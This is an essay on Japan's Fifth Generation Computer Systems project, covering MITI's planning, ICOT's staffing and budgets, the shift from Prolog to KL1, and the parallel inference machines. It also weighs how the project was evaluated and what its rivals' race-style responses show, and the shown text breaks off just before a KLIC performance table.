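# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project and the Record of State-Directed Technology Races

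## The question, the terms and computing around 1980

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) was a Japanese research programme, begun in 1982, to build parallel computers for artificial intelligence. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for it, and the newly founded Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo ran it with staff on loan from computer companies. The project was modest, with an investment of ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It looked much larger abroad, and the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described it as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the American drive to land on the Moon.

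Governments responded to the larger picture with programmes of their own. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) cites a count of some 20 other national programmes that followed the 1981 announcement. The United States, Britain and the European Community all launched big ones. Yet the project left no product that established itself in the market. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a review for the project's final evaluation, Treleaven thought the project's major impact outside Japan was on how governments organised research.

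A small plan thus set off large responses and then faded. This raises the questions of whether state planning sustains the pressure to race or lets it weaken, and how the results of state planning compare with those of the American computer industry, where firms mostly followed customers and investors.

### Terms

In a state-directed programme, a government sets the goal, budget and timetable for research or development, even if companies do the work. In commercially driven development, firms seeking customers or investors set the goals and the pace, even if public money paid for some of the underlying research.

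Most cases are partly state-directed and partly commercially driven. A ministry set the Japanese project's goal and funded it, but the researchers came from rival companies that expected to keep competing. American chip makers sold to private customers, but defence procurement also shaped what they developed. The useful test is who can change the goal. A firm that takes a subsidy but drops the product when customers lose interest is still commercially driven. If it must keep to a ministry's plan after its own managers have lost faith in it, it is part of a state-directed programme.

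Race pressure is the push on a developer to move faster or spend more because a rival may get there first. An announcement effect occurs when rivals react to a published plan before any result exists. The Japanese project is a very clear example. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, written in 1984, the computer scientist Brian Gaines called the announcement a shock because nobody had foreseen it, it came from an unexpected source, and it gave AI research a status that the field did not yet have in the West. Part of the alarm also came from confusion with a separate MITI-funded project, which had started work in January 1982 on a conventional supercomputer, a machine for fast numerical calculation that would compete with the successors of the American Cray-1. Gaines complained that much of the press coverage lumped the two projects together.

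Sustained pressure is race pressure that outlasts the first plan. Four signs count as evidence of it:

- the programme's budget keeps rising;
- private firms add money of their own;
- rivals continue to respond after the first shock;
- a successor takes up the same goal when the programme ends.

None of the four is conclusive alone. Governments often demand private money as a condition of support, and such money is weaker evidence of private enthusiasm than money firms invest voluntarily. In one Japanese computer project of the 1970s, the government offered ¥70.3 billion and required the firms to put in a similar amount. The opposite outcome is a stall, in which a programme loses its funds, staff or goal and no successor carries the goal on. A stalled programme may still have trained good researchers or produced ideas that others use later.

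### IBM and the computer generations

Around 1980 the American company IBM dominated the world market for mainframes, the large central computers that companies and governments used for their records and accounts. Its product launches set the pace for other makers, including Japan's. FONTAC, a joint Japanese project that ran from 1962 to 1966, aimed to compete with IBM's 1401, but IBM then released its 360 series and made the results obsolete. A second project, MITI's answer to the 360, was still running when IBM launched the 370 series, which also drove RCA and General Electric out of the American computer industry. Only the third project, from 1972 to 1976, succeeded. Its engineers aimed for compatibility with IBM's machines, and according to Ray, the Japanese makers eventually matched the 370 series' performance at prices 15 to 20 percent lower.

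河村 and 武田 (2014), in *通商産業政策（1980～2000年）の概要 （7） 機械情報産業政策*, a summary of the ministry's official policy history, judged that IBM still led every change of computer generation in the late 1970s. A company that matched a machine already on sale was therefore still following IBM. IBM was also making imitation harder. It released better-value models in quick succession, which shortened the time a competing machine could sell, and in 1978 it began to register its operating systems under copyright.

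The computer industry divided its history roughly into "generations". Gaines reproduced a scheme that an analyst named Withington drew up in 1974, when the fourth generation was just arriving and the fifth was a forecast.

| Generation | Years | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1953–58 | Vacuum tubes and delay lines | None |
| Second | 1958–66 | Transistors and magnetic cores | Compilers, input and output control |
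| Third | 1966–74 | Large-scale integrated circuits, interactive terminals | Operating systems, communications |
| Fourth | 1974–82 | Very large file stores, satellite computers | Virtual machines |
| Fifth (forecast) | From 1982 | Magnetic bubble, laser-holographic and distributed technology | Interactive languages, convenient simulations |

The generation scheme's dates mostly follow IBM's product families, although it looks like a history of technology. IBM kept upgrading the 360 design through the 1970s without much change to the basic architecture, so some specialists doubted that a fourth generation had happened. One of them, Rosen, pointed out in 1983 that if technology alone determined a computer's generation, the most powerful computers of 1979 and 1980 would belong to the second and third generations and a hobbyist's machine to the fifth.

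So the Japanese planners used the name "Fifth Generation" to claim that they would set the next generation of computers themselves, rather than simply taking the next number in an agreed sequence or waiting for IBM. They worked under the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body founded in 1967 with government and industry support. In its report at the end of the project, JIPDEC wrote that the name was meant to convey technology that was creative and pioneering by international standards.

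### MITI and the research consortium

The computer makers Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Oki were private companies and strong rivals. MITI steered them through protection from foreign competitors, subsidies, a state-backed leasing company and joint research, a list Ray takes from the scholar Marie Anchordoguy.

The first of these gave MITI leverage over IBM, which had a wholly owned subsidiary in Japan. In 1960 the ministry persuaded IBM to give Japanese makers access to its patents, though the deal included no practical help in using them. Most customers rented their computers, so makers waited years to recover their costs. The leasing company, which followed in 1961, bought machines from Japanese makers, paid promptly and rented them out at subsidised rates. Over 20 years the government lent it $2 billion at low interest. IBM's computers were often cheaper, more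 reliable and more powerful than the ones the leasing company supplied, but MITI accepted this in order to have a domestic industry later. In Ray's view, the scheme still kept some market discipline because it helped firms that were prepared to help themselves.

MITI had limited power over firms. After the 370 series appeared, it decided that Japan had too many computer makers and offered substantial money if the six would combine into two or three groups. The firms resisted, the Ministry of Finance cut MITI's budget, and the mergers never took place. MITI settled for three pairs of firms working on a joint project, and the firms quarrelled both within and between pairs. Government and industry were thus much less united than the picture, common in the West at the time, of "Japan Incorporated" acting as a single company. MITI did have time to pursue its policy because, although Japan was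 a democracy, the Liberal Democratic Party had governed it for most of the postwar period. Ray regards the consistency of support as critical to the policy.

The policy tool that foreigners noticed most was the research consortium, in which competing firms do research jointly, often with public money. The Japanese version was a temporary association with a fixed research agenda. The idea came partly from Britain. In the late 1950s the head of a MITI laboratory had admired Britain's industrial research associations, and a law of 1961 gave their Japanese counterparts legal status and tax benefits. The British were less impressed with the associations, and the director of one said that it was not run well, but that it was surprising to see it run at all.

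It is unclear how much the Japanese firms actually shared. In the earlier computer projects they usually divided the work, and each company did its part on its own premises. The project launched in response to the IBM 360 produced 39 patents, none of which involved more than one company. Ray thinks this was a strength, because the firms kept their secrets and their different approaches, and went on competing while the state helped all of them absorb foreign technology faster. The Fifth Generation project instead put researchers from rival companies together in one institute. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found this an effective way to work around a labour market in which researchers seldom changed employers, and credited the project with spreading new knowledge, but doubted whether it could be a model for later projects.

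### From catching up to the frontier

All the earlier computer consortia were trying to catch up with products that already existed elsewhere, so the planners knew what to aim for. IBM had shown that the machine could be built and that customers would pay for it. Japanese manufacturers only had to make it well and sell it for less, which they were very good at. According to 河村 and 武田, the ministry's semiconductor project of 1976 to 1980 also benefited from a clearly defined goal.

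A frontier project aims to build something nobody has built, so its planners must guess which approach will work. They must also guess at the market, since users' needs, competing technologies and prices may all have changed by the time the research is finished. Ray argues that when a state picks a technology before there is any market signal, developers probably move faster along the chosen path but give less attention to alternatives that might have turned out better. This drawback is small in a catch-up project, because somebody else has already tried the alternatives.

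Withington's table shows how hard it is to predict computing technology. He expected the fifth generation to use magnetic bubble memory, which lost out to semiconductors. He was more accurate about what the machines would be for, calling them "action aids" that would help run semi-automatic operations. Gaines found this a surprisingly apt description of the AI programs of the 1980s. His explanation was that social needs change continuously, while engineers use whatever technology is available and may switch abruptly. If Gaines is right, a ten-year plan is safer when it commits to a use than to a particular kind of machine.

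MITI organised the planning committee, with members from the computer firms, universities and state laboratories. In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the committee wrote that Japan "no longer need chase the more developed countries" and should set goals of leadership and creativity. It complained that existing computers had developed around numerical calculation, handled speech and images poorly, and depended on software that cost more and more to write.

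Their alternative drew on the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, commonly as rules, and applies it to new cases. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on bacterial infections. These programs were restoring the reputation of AI. Researchers had promised too much in the 1960s, when they hoped that simple networks of artificial neurons would organise themselves into something like a brain. Disappointment followed in the 1970s, and a very negative official report by James Lighthill in 1973 damaged the field in Britain. Researchers meanwhile narrowed their aims from general intelligence to particular tasks, and by the end of the decade some programs could match human experts at diagnosis. The promise was that such expertise could be copied, sold and used by people with no training in computing.

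Gaines saw a commercial reason for Japan to want this. In 1984 the semiconductor industry produced about 25 chips for every person in the world. He reasoned that only household consumers could absorb the growing supply in the long run, and that they would buy computers only if the machines became far easier to use. This was his own reconstruction of the plan's logic. He also asked whether the fifth generation was being oversold, as AI had been twenty years before.

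Western governments acted as if they had fewer doubts. They took the new plan seriously because of Japan's record in cars and semiconductors. But that record came from applied work, much of it catching up, and Japan had no comparable history in basic research. Ray concluded in 1993, when the outcome was known, that many Western programmes "reacted in the wrong way to the wrong signal". The distinction between applied and basic research would have been harder to act on in 1981.

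### Kinds of evidence

Budgets, schedules and other project records show what a government intended and what it paid for. They are weaker evidence of success, since the people who wrote them usually had a stake in the programme. Machine speed is harder to exaggerate, but the Japanese engineers measured it in logical inferences per second, which had little bearing on most of the work customers bought computers to do. Reviewers can judge quality and influence, though the sponsor often chooses them, as it did Treleaven.

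Histories of the rival programmes show which budgets changed after the Japanese announcement, but it is much harder to know what those governments would have spent anyway. Ray observes that Japan's competitors made extensive use of the project to justify intervention, which suggests that at least some officials found it a convenient argument for something they already wanted.

Statistical studies compare many firms or consortia and can estimate the size of an average effect. Their main difficulty is selection, because a ministry may choose firms that were already about to do well or rescue ones that were about to fail. Commercial firms are judged by their sales and market shares, but these also depend on exchange rates, management and luck. Economic models start from stated assumptions and derive when a race should speed up or fade, so they need outside evidence that the assumptions hold.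 The state AI programmes begun since 2017 are the closest to present conditions, but many of them are unfinished.

The record also allows some comparison between types of government, since democracies ran several of the programmes and two party-states, the Soviet Union and China, ran others. The sample is small, and the countries also differed in wealth and access to foreign technology.

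## How the Japanese project was planned, funded and staffed

### The study committees

MITI asked JIPDEC in the mid-1970s to investigate a computer that would break with existing theory and technology. JIPDEC set up a study committee in 1979, and the work took three years. It involved well over a hundred meetings and about as many people, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). Kahaner, an American mathematician working in Tokyo for the US Office of Naval Research, condensed accounts by two people inside the Japanese effort. Some of the money was a grant from a machine-industry fund that drew on the proceeds of betting on bicycle races, according to JIPDEC's interim report, *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究中間成果報告* (1980).

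Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the main committee, which included representatives of all six computer makers, a bank and a shipbuilder. Its three subcommittees covered uses and systems, basic theory, and computer architecture. According to the membership lists that JIPDEC printed in 1981, the makers' engineers sat on the architecture subcommittee, but nobody from the six firms sat on the one for basic theory. Seven of the theory subcommittee's 13 members and observers came from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, as did its chairman, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who later directed ICOT's research. The companies that would have to sell a fifth-generation computer therefore had little part in choosing the theory behind it.

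The committee considered five technologies: inference computers, large databases and knowledge bases, powerful workstations, systems that distribute functions among several machines, and supercomputers. It settled the project's objectives by the end of 1980 and spent the next year on technical details, social effects and organisation. Inference became the core of the plan, and MITI left supercomputers to another of its projects.

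The resulting proposal was specific. Conventional computers followed the von Neumann design, in which a processor carries out one instruction after another. The proposed computer would have many processors working at once, drawing inferences from a store of knowledge. A logic programming language would connect the hardware to the software. In logic programming, the programmer writes logical statements, and the computer runs the program by drawing inferences from them. The plan called for a prototype at the end of ten years, with a thousand processing elements performing between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. This was risky by Gaines's reasoning, because it committed the project to a type of machine, a style of programming and a speed.

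### Motives

JIPDEC's reasons for the project included low productivity in farming, fishing and services, the shortage of energy, and the cost of caring for an ageing population. The planners expected computers to help with all of these, but only if ordinary people could use them. The committee therefore wanted machines that could take in speech, pictures and documents and converse in everyday language. This mattered especially in Japan, where people write with thousands of characters and found Western keyboards awkward. The planners also wanted automatic translation to reduce misunderstandings between countries.

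Other reasons concerned Japan's position in the world. Western critics accused Japan of living off other countries' research. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, in a passage reproduced in the encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*, wrote that the project was meant to refute this by stimulating original work and giving the results to researchers everywhere. The committee wrote of a duty that came with economic power, but it also expected the technology to give Japan "bargaining power", which is closer to the language of a race.

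These aims were partly compatible. Original research could earn Japan credit abroad and give it something to trade. But MITI invited foreign institutes to take part and published interim results at international conferences, so Japanese firms could not expect to have the findings to themselves and had less reason to pay for the work.

The committee also regarded the project as an experiment in organising advanced research, because it expected most later national projects to need bodies of this kind.

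### The October 1981 conference

MITI presented the plan to Japanese and foreign specialists at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The ministry was still seeking a budget, and ICOT did not yet exist. JIPDEC's research and development plan, *第5世代のコンピュータ研究開発計画* (1982), is dated March 1982, five months after the conference. The foreign reaction to the conference was therefore strictly an announcement effect, a response to a proposal that did not yet have funding.

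The foreign attention may have helped MITI at home. The ministry had to negotiate with the Ministry of Finance every year, and a project that experts had come from abroad to discuss was presumably easier to defend. Kahaner's account records only that MITI sought the budget and prepared the conference at the same time.

### ICOT and its borrowed researchers

The government founded ICOT in 1982 through joint investment with private companies. It began with about 40 researchers, according to Michard (1992), who reported on the project's closing conference. They came from the computer makers, state laboratories and the telephone companies NTT and KDD.

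Most ICOT researchers were on loan from companies. They normally stayed three years before returning, and younger researchers replaced them. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, a reviewer in 1992 thought that returning staff had brought research habits and experience into Japanese industry. Rotation was also a drawback for a ten-year project, because people left when they had become most useful. ICOT seems to have extended some assignments for this reason. By the final stage, many of its researchers had been there for four or five years. Shunichi Uchida, who had served on the planning group and then worked at ICOT, considered this too long by the standards of the rotation system in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994).

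Most of the project's staff never moved to ICOT, the institute that the rival firms' researchers shared. They stayed with their own employers, much as in the earlier consortia. In fiscal 1991 (April 1991 to March 1992), ICOT had 90 researchers, while another 500 researchers, engineers and managers worked on subcontracts at the computer makers and at software houses.

Published staff numbers disagree partly because they count different groups. Ishikawa's figure of around 100 engineers fits ICOT alone, while Michard counted about 200 people at the institute in 1992, including foreign visitors. A count of everyone working on the project in its busiest year comes to nearly 600.

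The firms mainly contributed staff. In the semiconductor project of the late 1970s, each company had contributed resources that the others lacked. Odagiri and colleagues found that such complementary contributions may have mattered less in the Fifth Generation project.

### Planning in stages

The plan divided the ten years into a three-year initial stage for basic technologies, a four-year intermediate stage for small and medium subsystems, and a three-year final stage for the complete prototype. ICOT drew up the detailed plan for each stage only at the end of the previous one. According to its *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the budget was also to depend on what the researchers had achieved.

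These reviews changed the content considerably. The researchers started with Prolog, an existing logic language, but found that it had no basic means of running many processes at once, and designed a new language that did. The official final evaluation, 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会's *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), described a gradual narrowing of the research themes. The original plan included speech and image processing, but treating speech and images as knowledge turned out to require an enormous, well-organised store of background knowledge. From the intermediate stage the project concentrated on natural language and methods for representing knowledge, and it never built the conversational interfaces the planners had wanted. It also added unplanned applications, including the analysis of genetic data and a system for legal reasoning.

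So the project kept the parallel computer but gave up one of its main intended uses. This was reasonable for the researchers, since the computer was making progress and the interfaces were not. It was harder to reconcile with the original case for public funding, which rested on computers that anyone could talk to.

The schedule changed less than the content of the stages. MITI made only one change, extending the final stage from three years to four when it was half over, to allow for evaluating and improving the whole system. The project closed in March 1993 after 11 years.

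### The budget

The Ministry of Finance never guaranteed a sum for the whole project. MITI argued for the money one year at a time, so there was no fixed ten-year budget to measure overspending against. The table combines Kahaner's totals for each stage with the follow-on budgets that Uchida reported.

| Period | Fiscal years | Work | Total (billion yen) | Average per year (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
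| Initial stage | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | About 8 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate stage | 1985–88 | Subsystems | About 22 | 5.5 |
| Final stage as planned | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | About 21 | 7.0 |
| Extra year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Follow-on | 1993–94 | Transfer of software to ordinary computers | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The project's budget rose for a decade to a peak of ¥7.2 billion in fiscal 1991, then halved the next year, when the planned ten years were over. A rising budget is one of the four signs of sustained pressure, but here it is only moderate evidence that fear of rivals drove the spending. Building a large prototype costs more than studying its components, so a plan that moved from theory to hardware would have needed more money each year even without foreign competition.

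Even at its peak, the project was small compared with the industry it was meant to transform. Japan's electronics industry reportedly spent ¥2,150 billion on research in 1990. The project's funding in its peak year equaled about 0.3 percent of that, or a little over $50 million, while IBM alone spent several billion dollars a year on research and development. The government spent less on the project's eleven years of frontier research than the ¥70.3 billion it had offered for a single catch-up project in the 1970s.

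### Why the published totals differ

Most Japanese sources put the project's cost at about ¥54 billion for the 11 years to March 1993. They include the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page by Japan's main computing society. Ishikawa's more exact figure is ¥54.15 billion. Adding the two follow-on years brings it to ¥56.75 billion, which explains why some sources give ¥57 billion.

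The dollar figures vary much more, from $320 million to over $500 million, mainly because the yen more than doubled in value during the project. A dollar bought about 250 yen in 1982 and about 100 in 1994, so ¥54 billion is worth $216 million at the first rate and $540 million at the second. Ishikawa used a rate of 130, close to the 1992 rate, to get $417 million. A total of $320 million for ¥57 billion implies a rate of about 178, nearer the 1986 rate. None of these conversions is wrong, but a comparison with an American programme can change greatly with the year chosen. Yen figures are safer for following the project over time.

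Exchange rates do not explain the multibillion-dollar sums reported in some foreign newspapers, because ¥54 billion was worth less than $1 billion at every rate of the period.

### What the companies paid

MITI paid the whole research budget, according to Kahaner. These terms were more generous than those of the ministry's semiconductor project of 1976 to 1980. *"Hybrid" Organizations*, an American study of Japanese research bodies published by the National Academies Press, reports that the government covered 60 percent of that earlier project and that the companies had to repay the money if the technology made a profit. The companies in the Fifth Generation project still contributed by investing in ICOT when it was founded and giving up some of their young researchers for several years.

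There is therefore little sign of added private money. Companies left the parallel inference computer to the state, but they were willing to pay for AI that they thought they could sell. 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会 recorded that at the start of the project companies expected knowledge-based systems to become practical fairly soon, and that they put a great deal of their own effort into developing machine translation and similar products. Companies also experimented with expert systems but lacked established methods for developing them, which was partly why ICOT and JIPDEC opened a joint centre in 1986 to study and promote AI.

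The project's leaders told an American study team that their research was mainly basic and "pre-pre-competitive", meaning it was far from any product over which the companies would compete. On that view, full public funding was appropriate because no single firm would have taken the risk. Full public funding also meant that no firm had much of its own money at stake when government support ended.

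### The end of the project and the follow-on

A MITI committee began to review the project in November 1991. In an interim report in June 1992, the committee recommended moving the software onto existing computers, so that other researchers could use it, and continuing some basic research on knowledge processing. That month the project held its closing international conference in Tokyo. On 3 June, foreign scientists and Japanese evaluators met there in a closed session whose agenda included ICOT's work after March 1993, according to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992). A two-year follow-on was announced at the conference.

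The follow-on was started because nearly all the project's major software ran only on its own machines, which hardly anyone outside the project had. The follow-on's main task was to make this software run on the commercial parallel computers that were starting to appear. These were built mainly for numerical work and ran Unix, a widely used operating system.

The reduction in staff was already under way. Uchida gave the following numbers:

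| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Researchers at ICOT | Subcontracted company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 (October) | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 (April) | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

ICOT merged its seven research sections into two departments, dropped many of its more than 50 research themes, and moved the remaining 50 company staff into its own offices. Many long-serving researchers went back to their employers, though ICOT negotiated to keep the leaders of the most important work. It also recruited about 20 new people, many of whom had worked on the project at their companies. Although researchers in Japan seldom changed employers, about 30 others from the project had moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993, often after earning doctorates with their project research. Uchida considered them very important to the follow-on project.

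Computer companies did not take over the work MITI was giving up. The ministry's reviewers concluded that the results had high academic value but were too far from the market's needs for computer makers to turn them into products within a few years. ICOT therefore directed the follow-on work mainly at universities and research institutes. Uchida noticed more interest from computer companies by late 1994, but the institute was about to close.

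The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* says the government withdrew all its budget support in 1992, but public money continued for more than two years after that. The follow-on project adapted the original project's software to conventional processors rather than continuing the effort to replace the conventional computer. Judged by whether a successor pursued the same goal, the original project stalled, although it ended on schedule and in an orderly way.

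In South Korea, *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황, 1992) reported that the founding committee of MITI's next ten-year computer project, Real World Computing, met on 19 and 20 May 1992. The Fifth Generation project held its closing conference about two weeks later. ICOT's research centre was due to close in March 1995, and a department at a JIPDEC subsidiary continued to distribute the project's results until fiscal 1998, according to the *FGCS Digital Archive*.

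## What the project built and how it was judged

### A program made of rules

The project was a bet that logic programming could both express human knowledge and keep many processors busy. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps.

The example below finds train journeys, in the notation of Prolog, the best-known logic language.

```
link(tokyo, chiba).
link(tokyo, nagoya).
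link(nagoya, osaka).

route(X, Z) :- link(X, Z).
route(X, Z) :- link(X, Y), route(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines record which towns have a direct link. The sign ":-" means "if", and the comma between two conditions means "and". So there is a route from X to Z if a direct link joins them, or if X has a link to some town Y and there is a route from Y to Z. When a user asks for a route from Tokyo to Osaka, Prolog proceeds like this:

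1. It tries the first rule and finds no direct link.
2. It tries the second rule and takes the first town with a link from Tokyo, which is Chiba.
3. It looks for a route from Chiba to Osaka and finds none.
4. It goes back to its last choice and replaces Chiba with Nagoya.
5. It finds the link from Nagoya to Osaka, which completes the route.

The computer makes roughly one logical inference each time it matches a goal with a rule or fact, and LIPS measures logical inferences per second. Prolog automatically returns to earlier choices, which is called backtracking, so the programmer can define a route without explaining how to find one.

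Rules seemed easy to run in parallel because their logical meaning does not depend on the order in which the computer tries them. One processor could look for routes through Chiba while another looked for routes through Nagoya. This is called or-parallelism because either branch may supply the answer. And-parallelism means working on several conditions at once. If a traveller also needs a hotel room in Osaka, one processor can search for the room while another searches for the route. The two conditions in the second route rule are less suited to and-parallelism because the computer cannot plan the rest of the journey until it has chosen the town Y.

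Programmers of parallel machines normally had to divide the work by hand and keep the processors from interfering with one another. A logic program already showed which parts were independent, so the system might be able to divide the work itself. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski (2009) credited the Japanese with recognising this potential. The essay dates from the project's years but appeared online much later. Kowalski had long advocated logic programming as a foundation for all computing.

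### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT first built the PSI machines, which were single-processor workstations for Prolog. For the parallel computer, it could choose either a Prolog that explored several branches at the same time or a concurrent logic language. In a concurrent logic language, a program consists of many small processes that run simultaneously and pass data to each other through shared variables.

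Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, recalled that Koichi Furukawa of ICOT had considered a concurrent language even before the project started. Clark and his colleague Steve Gregory visited the institute in 1983, at the same time as Ehud Shapiro, who had invented such a language. Clark believed the three of them helped convince Furukawa's group to use one. The computer scientist Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses, and the project derived its core language, KL1 (Kernel Language 1), from it.

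A standard example of concurrent logic programming is a process that merges two streams of messages. *GLP* (Shapiro, 2026) gives a version in a recent descendant of these languages. One stream has so far delivered 1, 2 and 3, the other has delivered a and b, and either may deliver more. The process takes the first item from one stream, passes it on, swaps the two streams and repeats. It outputs 1, a, 2, b, 3, then waits for more. Another process can start using the 1 before the merging process reaches the 2.

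Backtracking works badly in such a system. If the merging process reversed its decision to send the 1, the system would have to find every process that had used it and undo their work, possibly on hundreds of processors. Concurrent logic languages avoid this through committed choice. Each rule begins with a short test called a guard, and the computer takes the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the others. Often this loses no correct answers. To find the larger of two numbers, for example, a programmer can write one rule with the guard "X is at least Y" and another with the guard "X is less than Y", so that only the correct rule can pass.

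In the train example, the search fails if the computer commits to Chiba, even though there is a route through Nagoya. A guard cannot easily prevent this, because KL1 allowed only simple tests in guards and nothing about the link to Chiba shows that it is a dead end. A KL1 programmer could still solve the problem, but had to write the search explicitly, for example by collecting every town with a link from Tokyo, starting a process for each one and merging the answers.

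KL1 made parallel execution manageable by leaving programmers some of the work that logic programming had promised to do for them. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, the word "kernel" in KL1's name reflected a hope of restoring Prolog's search later, which never happened. The history argues that the project lost some of Prolog's elegance and usefulness through the change, and arguably some of its influence.

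David Warren, who had written the first Prolog compiler, criticized KL1 in more detail in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. He argued that a KL1 program describes, at best, a parallel method for solving a problem rather than the problem itself. He found the language too low-level for most users and too high-level to serve as the machine's basic language, and he regretted that ICOT had not developed systems that find the parallelism in a program automatically. Warren's group at Bristol was building a competing system, Andorra-I, so he was not neutral. But Andorra-I combined Prolog's search with the main features of KL1, which supports his view that ICOT did not have to give up one to get the other.

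Warren thought KL1 had moved too far from logic, whereas Carl Hewitt thought ICOT should not have made logic the basis of everything. Hewitt was an inventor of the actor model, in which independent objects compute by sending each other messages. He wrote in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that ICOT had misjudged the importance of direct message passing.

ICOT's choice of a concurrent language was easier to defend on engineering grounds. Warren accepted that such a language might suit operating systems, and leaving out backtracking made the parallel system much simpler to build. ICOT also had to deliver a working machine by a fixed date.

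### The machines and their targets

ICOT and the computer makers first built the Multi-PSI, an experimental machine with 64 processors, and then five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM). They wanted to find out which arrangement of processors suited KL1 best. MITI's evaluation committee (電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会) listed the five models' specifications in its final report of March 1993.

| Model | Processors | Arrangement |
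|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | Clusters of 8 in a six-dimensional hypercube network |
| PIM/m | 256 | Single processors in a 16 by 16 grid |
| PIM/c | 256 | Clusters of 8, joined by a crossbar switch |
| PIM/i | 16 | Two clusters of 8 |
| PIM/k | 16 | One shared memory with two levels of cache |

PIM/p peaked at 156 MLIPS and PIM/m at 153. The committee called this the fastest inference speed in the world, about 100 times that of a large general-purpose computer, and compared it with an original goal of 100 MLIPS.

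But 100 MLIPS was only the bottom of the range in the early plan, which ran up to 1,000 MLIPS. The project reached about 150 MLIPS, less than a sixth of the upper figure. It also never built a single machine with the planned thousand processors. The largest of its five models had 512, and the committee could report more than 1,000 only by adding up all five.

Even so, progress was very fast. Warren recalled that when the project began, Prolog ran at 40,000 LIPS at best and large parallel machines hardly existed. PIM/m was nearly 4,000 times faster because it had 256 processors, each about 15 times faster than the old record.

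Both figures need some caution. The committee's report estimates about 150 MLIPS for PIM/p from the speed of one processor, apparently assuming that all 512 are fully busy. An inference in KL1 also achieves less than one in Prolog, because KL1 has no built-in search. Warren and another review from 1992, also titled *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, both noted this but accepted that ICOT had met its speed target.

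The committee judged some of the other goals generously. The plan had included a separate machine for storing and searching knowledge, and the committee considered this goal achieved because the PIMs had file systems. It was more candid about the speech and image interfaces, which the project had dropped for lack of background knowledge. The language researchers first built small systems that could hold a conversation about selected example sentences. These showed that a computer needed rules for connecting sentences as well as grammar for single ones. ICOT could not collect enough background knowledge itself, so it turned to grammars, tools and a dictionary of about 100,000 words, and looked to other projects for the rest, including CYC, the American attempt to encode encyclopaedic knowledge.

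### Speed on real programs

Peak speed is a poor measure of how well a parallel computer handles a complicated program, because processors may have to wait for data or for each other. A better measure is the speed-up, which is the time a program takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many. With 256 processors, the ideal speed-up is normally 256. The committee's report gives results for several applications.

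| Program | Processors | Speed-up | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (MGTP) | 256 | Over 200 | Over 78% |
| Simulation of chip logic | 256 | 166 | 65% |
| Search for similar legal cases | 64 | About 40 | About 63% |
| Solver for algebraic equations | 16 | About 6 | About 38% |
| Wiring of chips | 256 | 92 | 36% |
| Comparison of protein sequences | 256 | 85 | 33% |

The theorem prover was the most impressive. Nobody could predict which branches of its search for a mathematical proof would grow, so it had to divide the work among processors while the search was running. Uchida described its success in late 1991 as the first clear evidence that KL1 and the PIMs could solve a large AI problem. The prover also settled some open questions about quasigroups, algebraic structures whose multiplication tables contain each element exactly once in every row and column.

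The committee reported that MGTP running on 256 processors was 400 to 1,000 times faster than OTTER, a leading American prover, running on a Sun workstation. Parallel processing accounts for only part of this gap. MGTP was already two to five times faster than OTTER on a single PIM/m processor, and ICOT's researchers had found a proof method that needed far less memory and computation, which would have helped on an ordinary computer as well.

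The equation solver shows why a speed-up alone can mislead. On one of its hardest test problems, it took 443 minutes with one processor and 66 minutes with 16. A rival program solved the same problem in 90 minutes on a single processor. ICOT's solver was faster than other rivals on several smaller problems, but here most of the speed-up only made up for its slowness on one processor. Warren wrote that speed-ups were not enough and that ICOT needed to show its applications beat conventional ones built with similar effort.

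The committee thought ICOT's methods also saved programming effort. The researchers wrote the first version of the PIMOS operating system, about 44,000 lines of KL1, within roughly six months of completing the Multi-PSI. They built the chip simulator in about three person-months, which the committee estimated was less than a tenth of the usual effort. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) took the volume of software as proof that logic made programming more productive "by orders of magnitude".

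The claim that programming productivity had improved by orders of magnitude was too strong, since ICOT's programmers were unusually skilled and nobody had given the same tasks to a comparable team with conventional tools. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, researchers used an automatic programming tool to rebuild an industrial plant's control system that had originally been written by hand. The rebuild took about half the effort, a much smaller gain than claimed, and a system is usually easier to build the second time.

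### Comparison with ordinary processors

The follow-on project's KLIC compiler translated KL1 programs into C, a widely used programming language, so that they could run on commercial computers. ICOT released the single-processor version in November 1993. The table combines Uchida's figures for KLIC with the committee's figures for the PIMs.

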